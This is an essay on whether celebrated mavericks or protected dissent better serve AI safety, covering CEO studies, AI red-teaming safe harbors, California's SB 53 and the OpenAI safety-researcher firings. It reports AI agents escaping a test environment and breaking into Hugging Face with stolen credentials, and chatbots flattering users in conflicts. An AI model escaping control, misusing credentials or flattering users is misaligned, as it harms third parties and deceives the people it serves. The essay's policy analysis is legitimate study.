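Research on business leaders comes closer to testing the effect of admiration itself, and it offers some indirect support for the claim that people mistake defiance for competence. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders but were no more effective once they had, so groups seem to be drawn to a trait that doesn't predict good leadership. The researchers could explain the advantage by extraversion, however, so the groups may just have been choosing outgoing people. The result also concerns self-regard rather than rule-breaking.

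Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, studied fame more directly by comparing American chief executives who had won prestigious awards from national media organisations with similar chief executives who had not. After the awards, the winners' companies did worse than before and worse than the comparison companies, but the winners' pay still rose. Both share returns and operating results declined, according to the two economists' summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Superstar CEOs* (2009). Winners spent more time on outside activities such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. They were also more likely to manage earnings, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are.

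Comparing winners with equally successful non-winners mostly rules out the possibility that winners merely fall back to average. Magazines give awards after exceptional years, which are partly luck, so the following years would probably be worse even without an award. This would be a serious problem for a study that only compared winners before and after their awards. But if a winner and an equally successful non-winner had both been lucky, both should fall back by about the same amount, and the winners fell further.

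The comparison accounts only for things the researchers could measure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*, Malmendier and Tate concede that charisma might bring press attention, outside interests and volatile results together. Malmendier added, with some irony, that the magazines could be good at picking people who are about to underperform. Malmendier and Tate also found that earnings management became more frequent as a chief executive won more awards. That fits the idea that awards change behaviour, though a charismatic executive might both win more awards and be more willing to make the accounts look better.

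The earnings management matters more for safety than the share prices do. An executive who makes earnings look better than they are is hiding bad news from the people who oversee the company, and might also hide a safety problem. Malmendier and Tate found that awards did the most harm in companies with poor corporate governance, which suggests that a strong board can limit the damage. Their results don't show that awards are harmful overall, since the hope of winning one may make other executives work harder.

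In *It's All About Me* (2007), the management researchers Chatterjee and Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They defined narcissism as having a very inflated view of oneself and wanting others to keep reinforcing it. Few chief executives will take a personality test, so the researchers used indirect signs. Penn State's summary, *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), lists the prominence of the executive's photograph in the annual report, how often press releases named the executive, how often the executive used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews, and how far the executive's cash and other pay exceeded that of the second-highest earner.

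Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. They had bigger wins, bigger losses and less steady results, but on average they did no better or worse than other companies. An investor who owns shares in many companies can accept this because the wins make up for the losses, but a very good year for safety does nothing for people who died in a very bad one. If narcissistic leaders produce the same swings in safety as in profits, an average record could still include a catastrophe.

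Four years later the two researchers tested the effect of praise. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, examined 131 large takeovers between 2001 and 2008. They measured the premium each buyer paid, meaning the amount above the target company's share price four weeks before the announcement. They also scored how warmly the press had written about the buyer's chief executive in the previous year. These are the premiums their model estimated:

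| Buyer's chief executive | No recent praise | One highly favourable article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less narcissistic | 28% | 35% |
| Highly narcissistic | 29% | 43% |

For an acquisition target worth $1 billion, one glowing article was associated with a less narcissistic chief executive paying about $70 million more, and a highly narcissistic one paying about $140 million more. The estimates control for the buyer's recent share returns, so they don't simply reflect successful companies having both good press and more money. Without praise, narcissism made almost no difference to the price paid. The press also provided little correction, since fewer than 3% of the articles were negative.

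Chatterjee and Hambrick found a similar response to praise among 152 chief executives in the computer industry, measured by total spending on acquisitions, research and equipment. The narcissists' spending in that sample changed little after either poor or excellent results. In the takeover sample, narcissists and other executives showed no clear difference in how they responded to results. *Why Narcissistic CEOs Take Bigger Risks When Business Is Booming* (Steimer, 2025) describes a newer study that linked narcissism to greater risk-taking after strong results. Researchers therefore disagree about how narcissists respond to their companies' performance, but the finding about praise held in both of the 2011 samples.

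That finding has limits too. Chatterjee and Hambrick did not examine whether the risks paid off, so the extra spending could have been wise. Journalists may prefer to write about executives who are already planning something bold. Awards, as opposed to articles, had no detectable effect. But executives had recently won one in only 48 of the 542 company-years in the computer sample, and the takeover sample had too few awards to test.

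The psychologist Pavlína Honsová, who co-wrote a meta-analysis of this research, also criticizes how narcissism is measured. In Prague University of Economics and Business' *Is a narcissistic boss an asset or a liability for a company*, she calls indirect signs such as the size of a signature or the space an executive takes up in an annual report unreliable. This weakens any claim about personality, but it weakens claims about celebrated leaders less, because an executive with a huge photograph and far more pay than anyone else is prominent and probably powerful, whatever their personality.

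The closest evidence that objections fade comes from boardrooms. Inside State Government's *Study finds narcissistic CEOs drive boards to higher risk decisions* describes how Christopher Tuggle and three colleagues analysed the emotional tone of board meeting transcripts from 88 public companies, covering 197 chief executives over 20 years. Strategic Management Society's *Understanding How CEO Narcissism Can Shape Risk Taking* explains that narcissistic chief executives steer directors towards a more optimistic tone about risky proposals, and the boards then put more resources into those proposals. Over time, these executives also fill their boards with sympathetic directors. But an optimistic discussion can still include objections, and directors are in a different position from an engineer who could lose her job for reporting a fault.

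### How well the findings fit AI

The computer executives are a reasonable match for the people who run AI companies, because both work in fast-moving industries that reward bold bets. Malmendier and Tate found the worst effects of fame where governance was poor, and founder control makes it harder for a board to restrain a chief executive. Fame could therefore plausibly have the same effects on a founder whom nobody can outvote. Founders might still behave differently from hired managers, because they often have much more of their own money in the company.

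These studies measured profits, share returns, spending and accounting, which are a poor match for AI safety, and none counted accidents or injuries. The records of car makers, submersible builders and AI labs are more relevant than takeover premiums. The awards also honoured business success, whereas the worry about mavericks is that people praise them for defying rules.

In comments quoted by the American Management Association, Chatterjee and Hambrick said that bold leaders should do well in adventurous industries such as computing but might do harm in "more stable settings". Developing a new AI model looks like adventurous work, but running it in a hospital or a power grid requires steadiness. A temperament that suits the laboratory could therefore become a liability as customers put AI to more critical uses.

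This research has little bearing on people who warn about AI's dangers. Yudkowsky, for example, doesn't run a frontier lab, and his employees aren't keeping quiet about faults in a product. If admiring him does harm, it more likely does so by making his followers too slow to notice when he is wrong.

### Contempt for other people's expertise

Other critics object to what celebrated technologists believe. In *The Anti-Intellectualism of the Silicon Valley Elite*, an essay in *The Nation*, Spiers (2026) argues that the industry's leaders despise learning that doesn't make money. The historian Richard Hofstadter described American anti-intellectualism as usually aimed at the educated from below. Spiers thinks it now comes from within the educated elite, among rich men convinced they have nothing left to learn. Her examples include Thiel's campaign against going to college and Andreessen's boast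 that he avoids introspection. She says such men surround themselves with yes-men and "reflexively deride" everyone else's expertise.

If she is right, these people would ignore a safety engineer, and the chatbots they consult may flatter them rather than correct them. Spiers cites a *New York Times* report that nearly a dozen leading AI models took users' side in personal conflicts 49% more often than people did.

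Spiers's essay is a polemic, and it is more about democracy than accidents. It relies on public remarks by a handful of men and gives no evidence about what happens when someone at their companies reports a fault. Thiel has a low opinion of universities, but he may still listen to engineers. Some of her claims about motive are hard to check, such as the claim that these men fear educated workers would challenge their control.

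Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a broader argument in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements aim to improve human beings with technology, while others give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements overlap and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people in these movements use visions of utopia or extinction to justify dangerous projects, and neglect harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by biased algorithms.

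This critique applies to people who warn about AI as much as to those who build it. Gebru and Torres treat people who want AI as fast as possible and people who expect it to kill everyone as two sides of the same movement, although they want very different policies. Kroll and colleagues cite the critique with approval, and reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself because they think it draws attention away from real systems. Their lessons about organisations don't depend on that view. Someone who fears losing control of AI has at least as much reason as they do to want a lab where engineers can report bad news.

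The grouping itself is open to question. The writer Ozy Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat quite different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical", and Torres replied that this was in the eye of the beholder.

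Even if the history is right, attacking an ideology does not show that its holders build unsafe products. Developers can build reliable or dangerous products whatever their views or the origins of those views. To show that the beliefs contribute to the danger, critics would need to compare what different developers built, how often it failed, and how they responded to warnings.

Gebru and Torres make one argument about the products, which is that AI meant to do anything at all is "unscoped" and therefore inherently unsafe. An engineer can test a bridge against a stated load, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose system, so no set of tests can cover them all. "Inherently" may be too strong, since developers can test for particular dangers and restrict particular uses. The difficulty is still real, but a cautious government laboratory that built such a system would face it just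 as a celebrated founder would.

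## The view that safety needs protected dissent rather than admired individuals

Supporters of the third position accept that independent people catch dangers institutions miss, and that organisations lose warnings when nobody can question their leaders. They conclude that reporting a danger should be an ordinary part of the job and should not require special courage or make anyone famous.

Protected dissent is disagreement that rules shield from retaliation and direct to someone who can act on it. An engineer who can write to a regulator without losing her job is shielded from retaliation, but she achieves little if the regulator cannot order a change. No single writer defends the whole position. Journalists have criticized the celebrity of technologists, while security researchers and lawyers have designed most of the protections.

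### Whether personalities distract from rules

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico in autumn 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. In *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, Aronoff (2026) thinks the remark was bad, but that it is worse that Altman dominates the public conversation. Aronoff argues that executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies.

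Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) makes a similar case. It responds to a *New Yorker* profile that opens with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, doubting that Altman should have his "finger on the button". Jacobin argues that the industry would demand scale and speed at the public's expense no matter who led it.

This view may underrate individuals, since a founder whom nobody can overrule could delay a release that a weaker chief executive would have to approve. Attention to executives also doesn't have to reduce attention to regulation, since someone shocked by Altman's remark might want regulation more. Both essays are polemics, and neither measures whether coverage of AI laws falls when coverage of executives rises.

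A more cynical version of the argument is that AI companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts share them. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This answers the charge of insincerity well, but it doesn't resolve Aronoff's complaint, because a sincere executive can still crowd out everyone else.

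Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that people should pay less attention to chief executives and more to the researchers who build the models. An accomplished technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers earn $5 million a year or more, and losing them could be fatal to a lab. The essay suggests that researchers use this bargaining power to elect a representative to their company's board, or to form works councils, which are staff bodies that management must consult.

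Staff with bargaining power won't necessarily use it for safety. In one of the essay's own examples, OpenAI staff revolted and forced the board to take Altman back after it fired him in 2023. The essay also concedes that when worried researchers resign, others replace them. The scarcity of researchers might not last. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would leave human researchers with much less bargaining power.

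### How computer security put hackers to use

Computer security is the best precedent for protected dissent, because companies there learned to work with people they had treated as criminals. Someone who probed a system to show it was insecure could face a lawsuit or prosecution. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue those who get around digital locks.

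The industry gradually settled on a procedure called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company and keeps the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, while the company repairs it. The researcher can then publish. The secrecy protects users from criminals who would exploit an unrepaired flaw, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry.

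Many companies added bug bounties, payments for valid reports of security flaws. Netscape began paying for reports of flaws in its web browser in 1995. Companies also began publishing safe harbors, promises not to sue researchers who follow stated rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for "good-faith" security research. It defined this as testing done solely to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security.

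A hacker can do all this without liking or trusting the company. Levy's hackers dreamed of rewiring an annoying traffic light themselves. A hacker with the same low opinion of the traffic department can now report the fault, perhaps collect a fee, and publicly embarrass the department if it does nothing. The procedure keeps the hacker independent and removes most of the danger to bystanders.

The precedent fits some AI dangers better than others. A hacker can usually prove a software flaw exists by exploiting it on a test machine, and the company can usually repair it. A researcher who thinks a lab is training models faster than it can learn to control them has no comparable way to prove it, and no patch would fix the problem.

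### Safe harbors for testing AI

The closest match is a flaw an outsider can find by using a finished model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined how seven AI companies treated people who looked for such flaws. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One common method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

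The terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of this testing. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins. Someone who got a chatbot to produce hate speech or dangerous instructions usually had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

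Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would promise not to sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Protection would depend on researchers' conduct rather than their identity, so a criminal could not gain it by claiming to be a researcher. The company would also no longer be the sole judge of good faith.

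Under a technical safe harbor, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. This is difficult because a researcher checking whether a model will explain how to build a weapon types the same words as someone who wants to build one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse, or that suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent review.

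The proposal has limits that its authors acknowledge. A company that promises not to sue still can't promise that the state won't prosecute, and some jurisdictions make it a crime to generate certain images even for a test. Their evidence that fear deters research came from informal discussions among people who had done such research anyway. That sample leaves out everyone who gave up, so it can't show how much testing the companies' terms prevented.

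In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group added a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send them to every affected company. Sharing reports matters more in AI than in much ordinary software because one jailbreak often works on several firms' models.

Companies have adopted these ideas unevenly. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a safe harbor for AI research. Firms that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if others sue them.

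Joining the HackerOne framework is voluntary. Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control. OpenAI chose the members of its own testing network and decided what work to commission from them, sometimes as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to coordinate the timing with the company.

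Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on the most capable AI models and found that none includes a safe harbor for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers, so they don't forbid such research. But one Michigan bill would require developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by blocking researchers whose requests look like an attacker's.

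### What protects employees

Outside testers can examine only the models they have access to. Employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also know what their employers have decided not to release or not to fix, but they have more to lose by saying so. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower law was little help to people like him, because it protects reports of lawbreaking and the dangers they feared were not illegal.

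California responded with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to prevent such a report. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

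Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and show the reports every quarter to directors and senior officers, except any director or officer accused in a report.

The rules of evidence favour an employee who sues, who has to show that reporting the danger was probably one factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court considering a temporary order against the company must also consider whether the case would frighten other employees into silence.

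The law is narrower than these procedures suggest. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI escaping its controllers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger to 49 people would not count, whereas New York protects workers who report a significant danger to one person. Few employees could predict whether a new kind of accident would meet the threshold.

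SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a trivial sum for companies with revenues above $500 million, though an employee who wins a lawsuit can also receive damages.

Earlier drafts also protected contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, late in talks with the industry. A representative of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies worried about their trade secrets and thought some employees might abuse broad protections.

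SB 53 protects some reports made before harm occurs, although the newspaper lists it as protecting none in its comparison with other safety laws. A covered employee may report a foreseeable catastrophe. LawAI adds that any employee may report a breach of the law itself to the authorities, such as a lab's false statement about its risks. This second protection may be more useful, since a false statement is easier to document than a future disaster.

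### The OpenAI firings

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much these details matter. That July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

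On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of their conduct.

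Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

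The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Choosing between them would require seeing the policies, the messages to METR and records of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

SB 53 might not have helped even if the researchers' account is right. The law lists the people to whom a covered employee may report, such as the attorney general. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, even evaluators the employer has invited in to investigate, so a message to METR would apparently be unprotected unless another law covered it.

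Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case that is just as hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof suits this kind of dispute, but a worry about children using a chatbot would rarely meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

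### Evaluators inside the labs

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with third-party evaluators that autumn, amid doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

OpenAI had also promised to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. According to Chan, the three researchers it fired used their letter to urge OpenAI to keep that promise. SB 53 adds a little pressure, because a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish how much third-party evaluators were involved, but the law requires no minimum involvement.

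An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the lab, could have advantages over a lone whistleblower. Evaluators work for someone else, so the lab cannot fire them, and they can compare what employees tell them with the lab's public statements. If their agreement with the lab lets them publish, they can also criticise the lab without anyone having to give up a career.

An outside evaluator's independence depends largely on its terms with the lab, though. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can legally enter the bank and order it to change its practices, while an evaluator invited by a lab needs the lab's continued agreement. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation. A lab might also insist on a right to redact or delay reports. It would have good reasons to remove a technique for attacking its models, but readers would have to trust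 someone's word that the deleted passage contained nothing else.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. If researchers conclude from the October firings that talking to outsiders is dangerous, an evaluator with access to every document could still miss the important one.

### When nobody acts on a report

The first objection to protected dissent is that companies and governments can ignore it, as managers overrode the engineers who warned against Challenger's last launch. SB 53 requires companies to show directors employees' reports every quarter but doesn't require the directors to act on them. LawAI finds the same weakness in how the state handles reports. Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make them change their behaviour. Employees can warn the attorney general, who has no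 clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object that the law leaves employees with most of the moral responsibility for revealing risks. They think the state could still make the law work by interpreting it well. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law's basic approach, which is to let companies design their own safety practices while officials gather evidence and check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But Ziosi and colleagues say California needs stronger evaluators and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

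A related danger is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The late amendments to SB 53 may be an example, though protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim. In September 2026 six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the White House on a plan for independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as self-regulation, so a company that broke its promise would face little more than embarrassment.

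Few people understand frontier models well enough to write or enforce rules for them, and these people move between employers. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves make it harder to find a supervisor with no past or future connection to the companies, though they aren't evidence of bias.

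Computer security partly solves the problem of ignored warnings by letting hackers publish a report 90 days after they send it to the company. SB 53 gives employees no equivalent, because it doesn't protect disclosure to the public. The European Union's whistleblower directive comes closer, since it can protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act on their report. An AI version of the deadline would need exceptions, because publishing instructions for a biological weapon would do more harm than a company's delay in responding. It could still let an employee disclose that a warning existed and that nobody had answered it.

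### When only a famous person is heard

The second objection is that rules cannot make anyone pay attention. Few of the 1,580 researchers in Alexander's survey could get a newspaper to report their fears about AI, while Altman can do it with one sentence to Politico. If famous people had left the matter to official channels, the public might have heard much less about the danger.

The history of computer security gives the objection some support. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht, using their online nicknames, told a US Senate committee that they could make the Internet unusable within half an hour. They got that hearing partly because they were well-known hackers. Johnson calls the Justice Department's 2022 policy a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy, so people whom other hackers admired helped create the rules that made heroes less necessary.

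Fame does not show who is right, however. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for the same line of research, yet Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun has dismissed the idea. Both are famous, so a listener cannot use fame to choose between them. Hinton's case is also weaker support for celebrating mavericks than it appears, because he earned his standing through scientific work that his colleagues checked. People would probably have listened to him even if he had never defied anyone.

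The objection is stronger as a description of the present than as an argument against better rules. Publicity protected Kokotajlo when the law did not. A law voiding agreements like the one he refused to sign would have spared him, and colleagues unknown to reporters, the risk of refusing.

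## Whether outsiders recognised the danger of AI before institutions did

Established scientists were the first to warn that machines might escape human control, and their institutions did almost nothing about it. Some 35 years later, people with no standing in the field made the danger their full-time cause, and several of the field's most respected scientists later joined them. Defenders of mavericks can therefore point to real foresight, but seeing the danger first is different from getting anyone to act on it.

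### Two early warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he warned that a machine that learns may act faster than its operators can correct it, so they should be sure they really want the goal they give it. Four months later, Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play checkers, published a rebuttal in the same journal, arguing that a machine can only carry out the intentions of the people who program it.

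Wiener was willing to defy authority while remaining a professor. In 1947 he publicly refused to send a missile researcher a copy of his wartime work, and said he would publish nothing more that might help "irresponsible militarists".

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued in 1965, while working at Oxford, that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

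Good's article nevertheless opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. According to the journalist James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Neither man's warning led to a research programme, although both came from respected scientists in respectable publications.

### The Singularity Institute and its donors

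Yudkowsky, the best-known person to warn about the danger of AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He was 20, had attended neither high school nor university, and held no other position. The institute originally aimed to build a self-improving AI quickly, because Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. By about 2003 he had decided that this assumption was a serious mistake and that an AI could be extremely capable and still pursue goals that would be terrible for people.

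The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions from inside universities. He had written about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, since the late 1990s, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2008 Oxford University Press published a collection he co-edited on global catastrophes, which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. The next edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited that chapter. Yudkowsky was self-taught, but a university, a publisher and two established computer scientists helped his argument reach students all over the world.

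Most of the field remained unconcerned. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote that some people were concerned about superintelligence, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

Rich individuals paid for much of the early work. Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1 million, and met the founders of DeepMind through its annual conference. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, was another major donor. This supports the case for private money outside the usual channels, since a committee of AI professors would probably have rejected a grant application from the institute. But the support depended on the donors' opinions, which can change, and Thiel's opinion of Yudkowsky has.

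Universities have not been reliable supporters either. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, after its philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. By then governments were setting up AI safety bodies.

### When leading AI scientists joined

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, began warning the public in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Russell's main worry, similar to Wiener's, was that a machine would pursue a badly chosen goal too well. In January 2015 he helped write an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, which many AI researchers signed. Musk gave $10 million for such research, and Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Other experts were dismissive. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying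 about overpopulation on Mars.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work made today's AI possible, changed their minds about its dangers in 2023, after ChatGPT was released. Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that he resigned to speak freely about the risks. He explained that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, wrote that researchers find it hard to accept conclusions that cast doubt on the value of their own work, and that he had been no exception. His account of his own error supports the argument that insiders overlook unwelcome dangers.

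These two were much harder to ignore than Yudkowsky had been. In May 2023 they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council that July and later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety backed by about 30 governments.

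### What surveys of AI researchers found

A few famous signatories could be unrepresentative, so the views of ordinary researchers matter too. The survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites is the fourth in a series led by Katja Grace, after rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace's group collected the answers in 2024 but didn't publish them until 2026, so they don't reflect the models of the past two years.

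Alexander also reports that 72% of these researchers wanted society to give safety research higher priority. The majority who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment may not be much larger than the share who did in 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported as between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the survey method, mostly for the 2023 round, and says the other rounds were very similar. In 2023 the organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and the organisers paid respondents. About 15% answered. Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about AI in general, another about AI that people could not control, and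 the third about the next hundred years.

Frightened researchers may have been more likely to reply to the survey. Grace checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence against biased recruitment, but it also shows that many estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

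Some of the people Grace invited objected to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, said the questions were written from the perspective of "AI-doomers" and doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Critics also pointed out that supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat, had helped fund Grace's group.

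The wording of such questions can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts acknowledges a study in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, and accepts that individual forecasts are unreliable. She makes the more modest claim that the results disprove the old assurance that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and the survey is strong evidence for that claim.

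A larger survey seems at first to contradict hers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, other misuse and misinformation were all more common answers. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

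Both sets of results can be true, since someone may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues give their survey's response rate as 7.6%, but Grace puts it at 4%. The higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. Counting only the 4,260 responses analysed gives 4.3%. Either rate is well below the 15% for Grace's own survey, so O'Donovan's sample may be less representative despite its size.

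Later surveys used different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

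### Whether the warnings are sincere

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted, he insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", though critics suspected it was.

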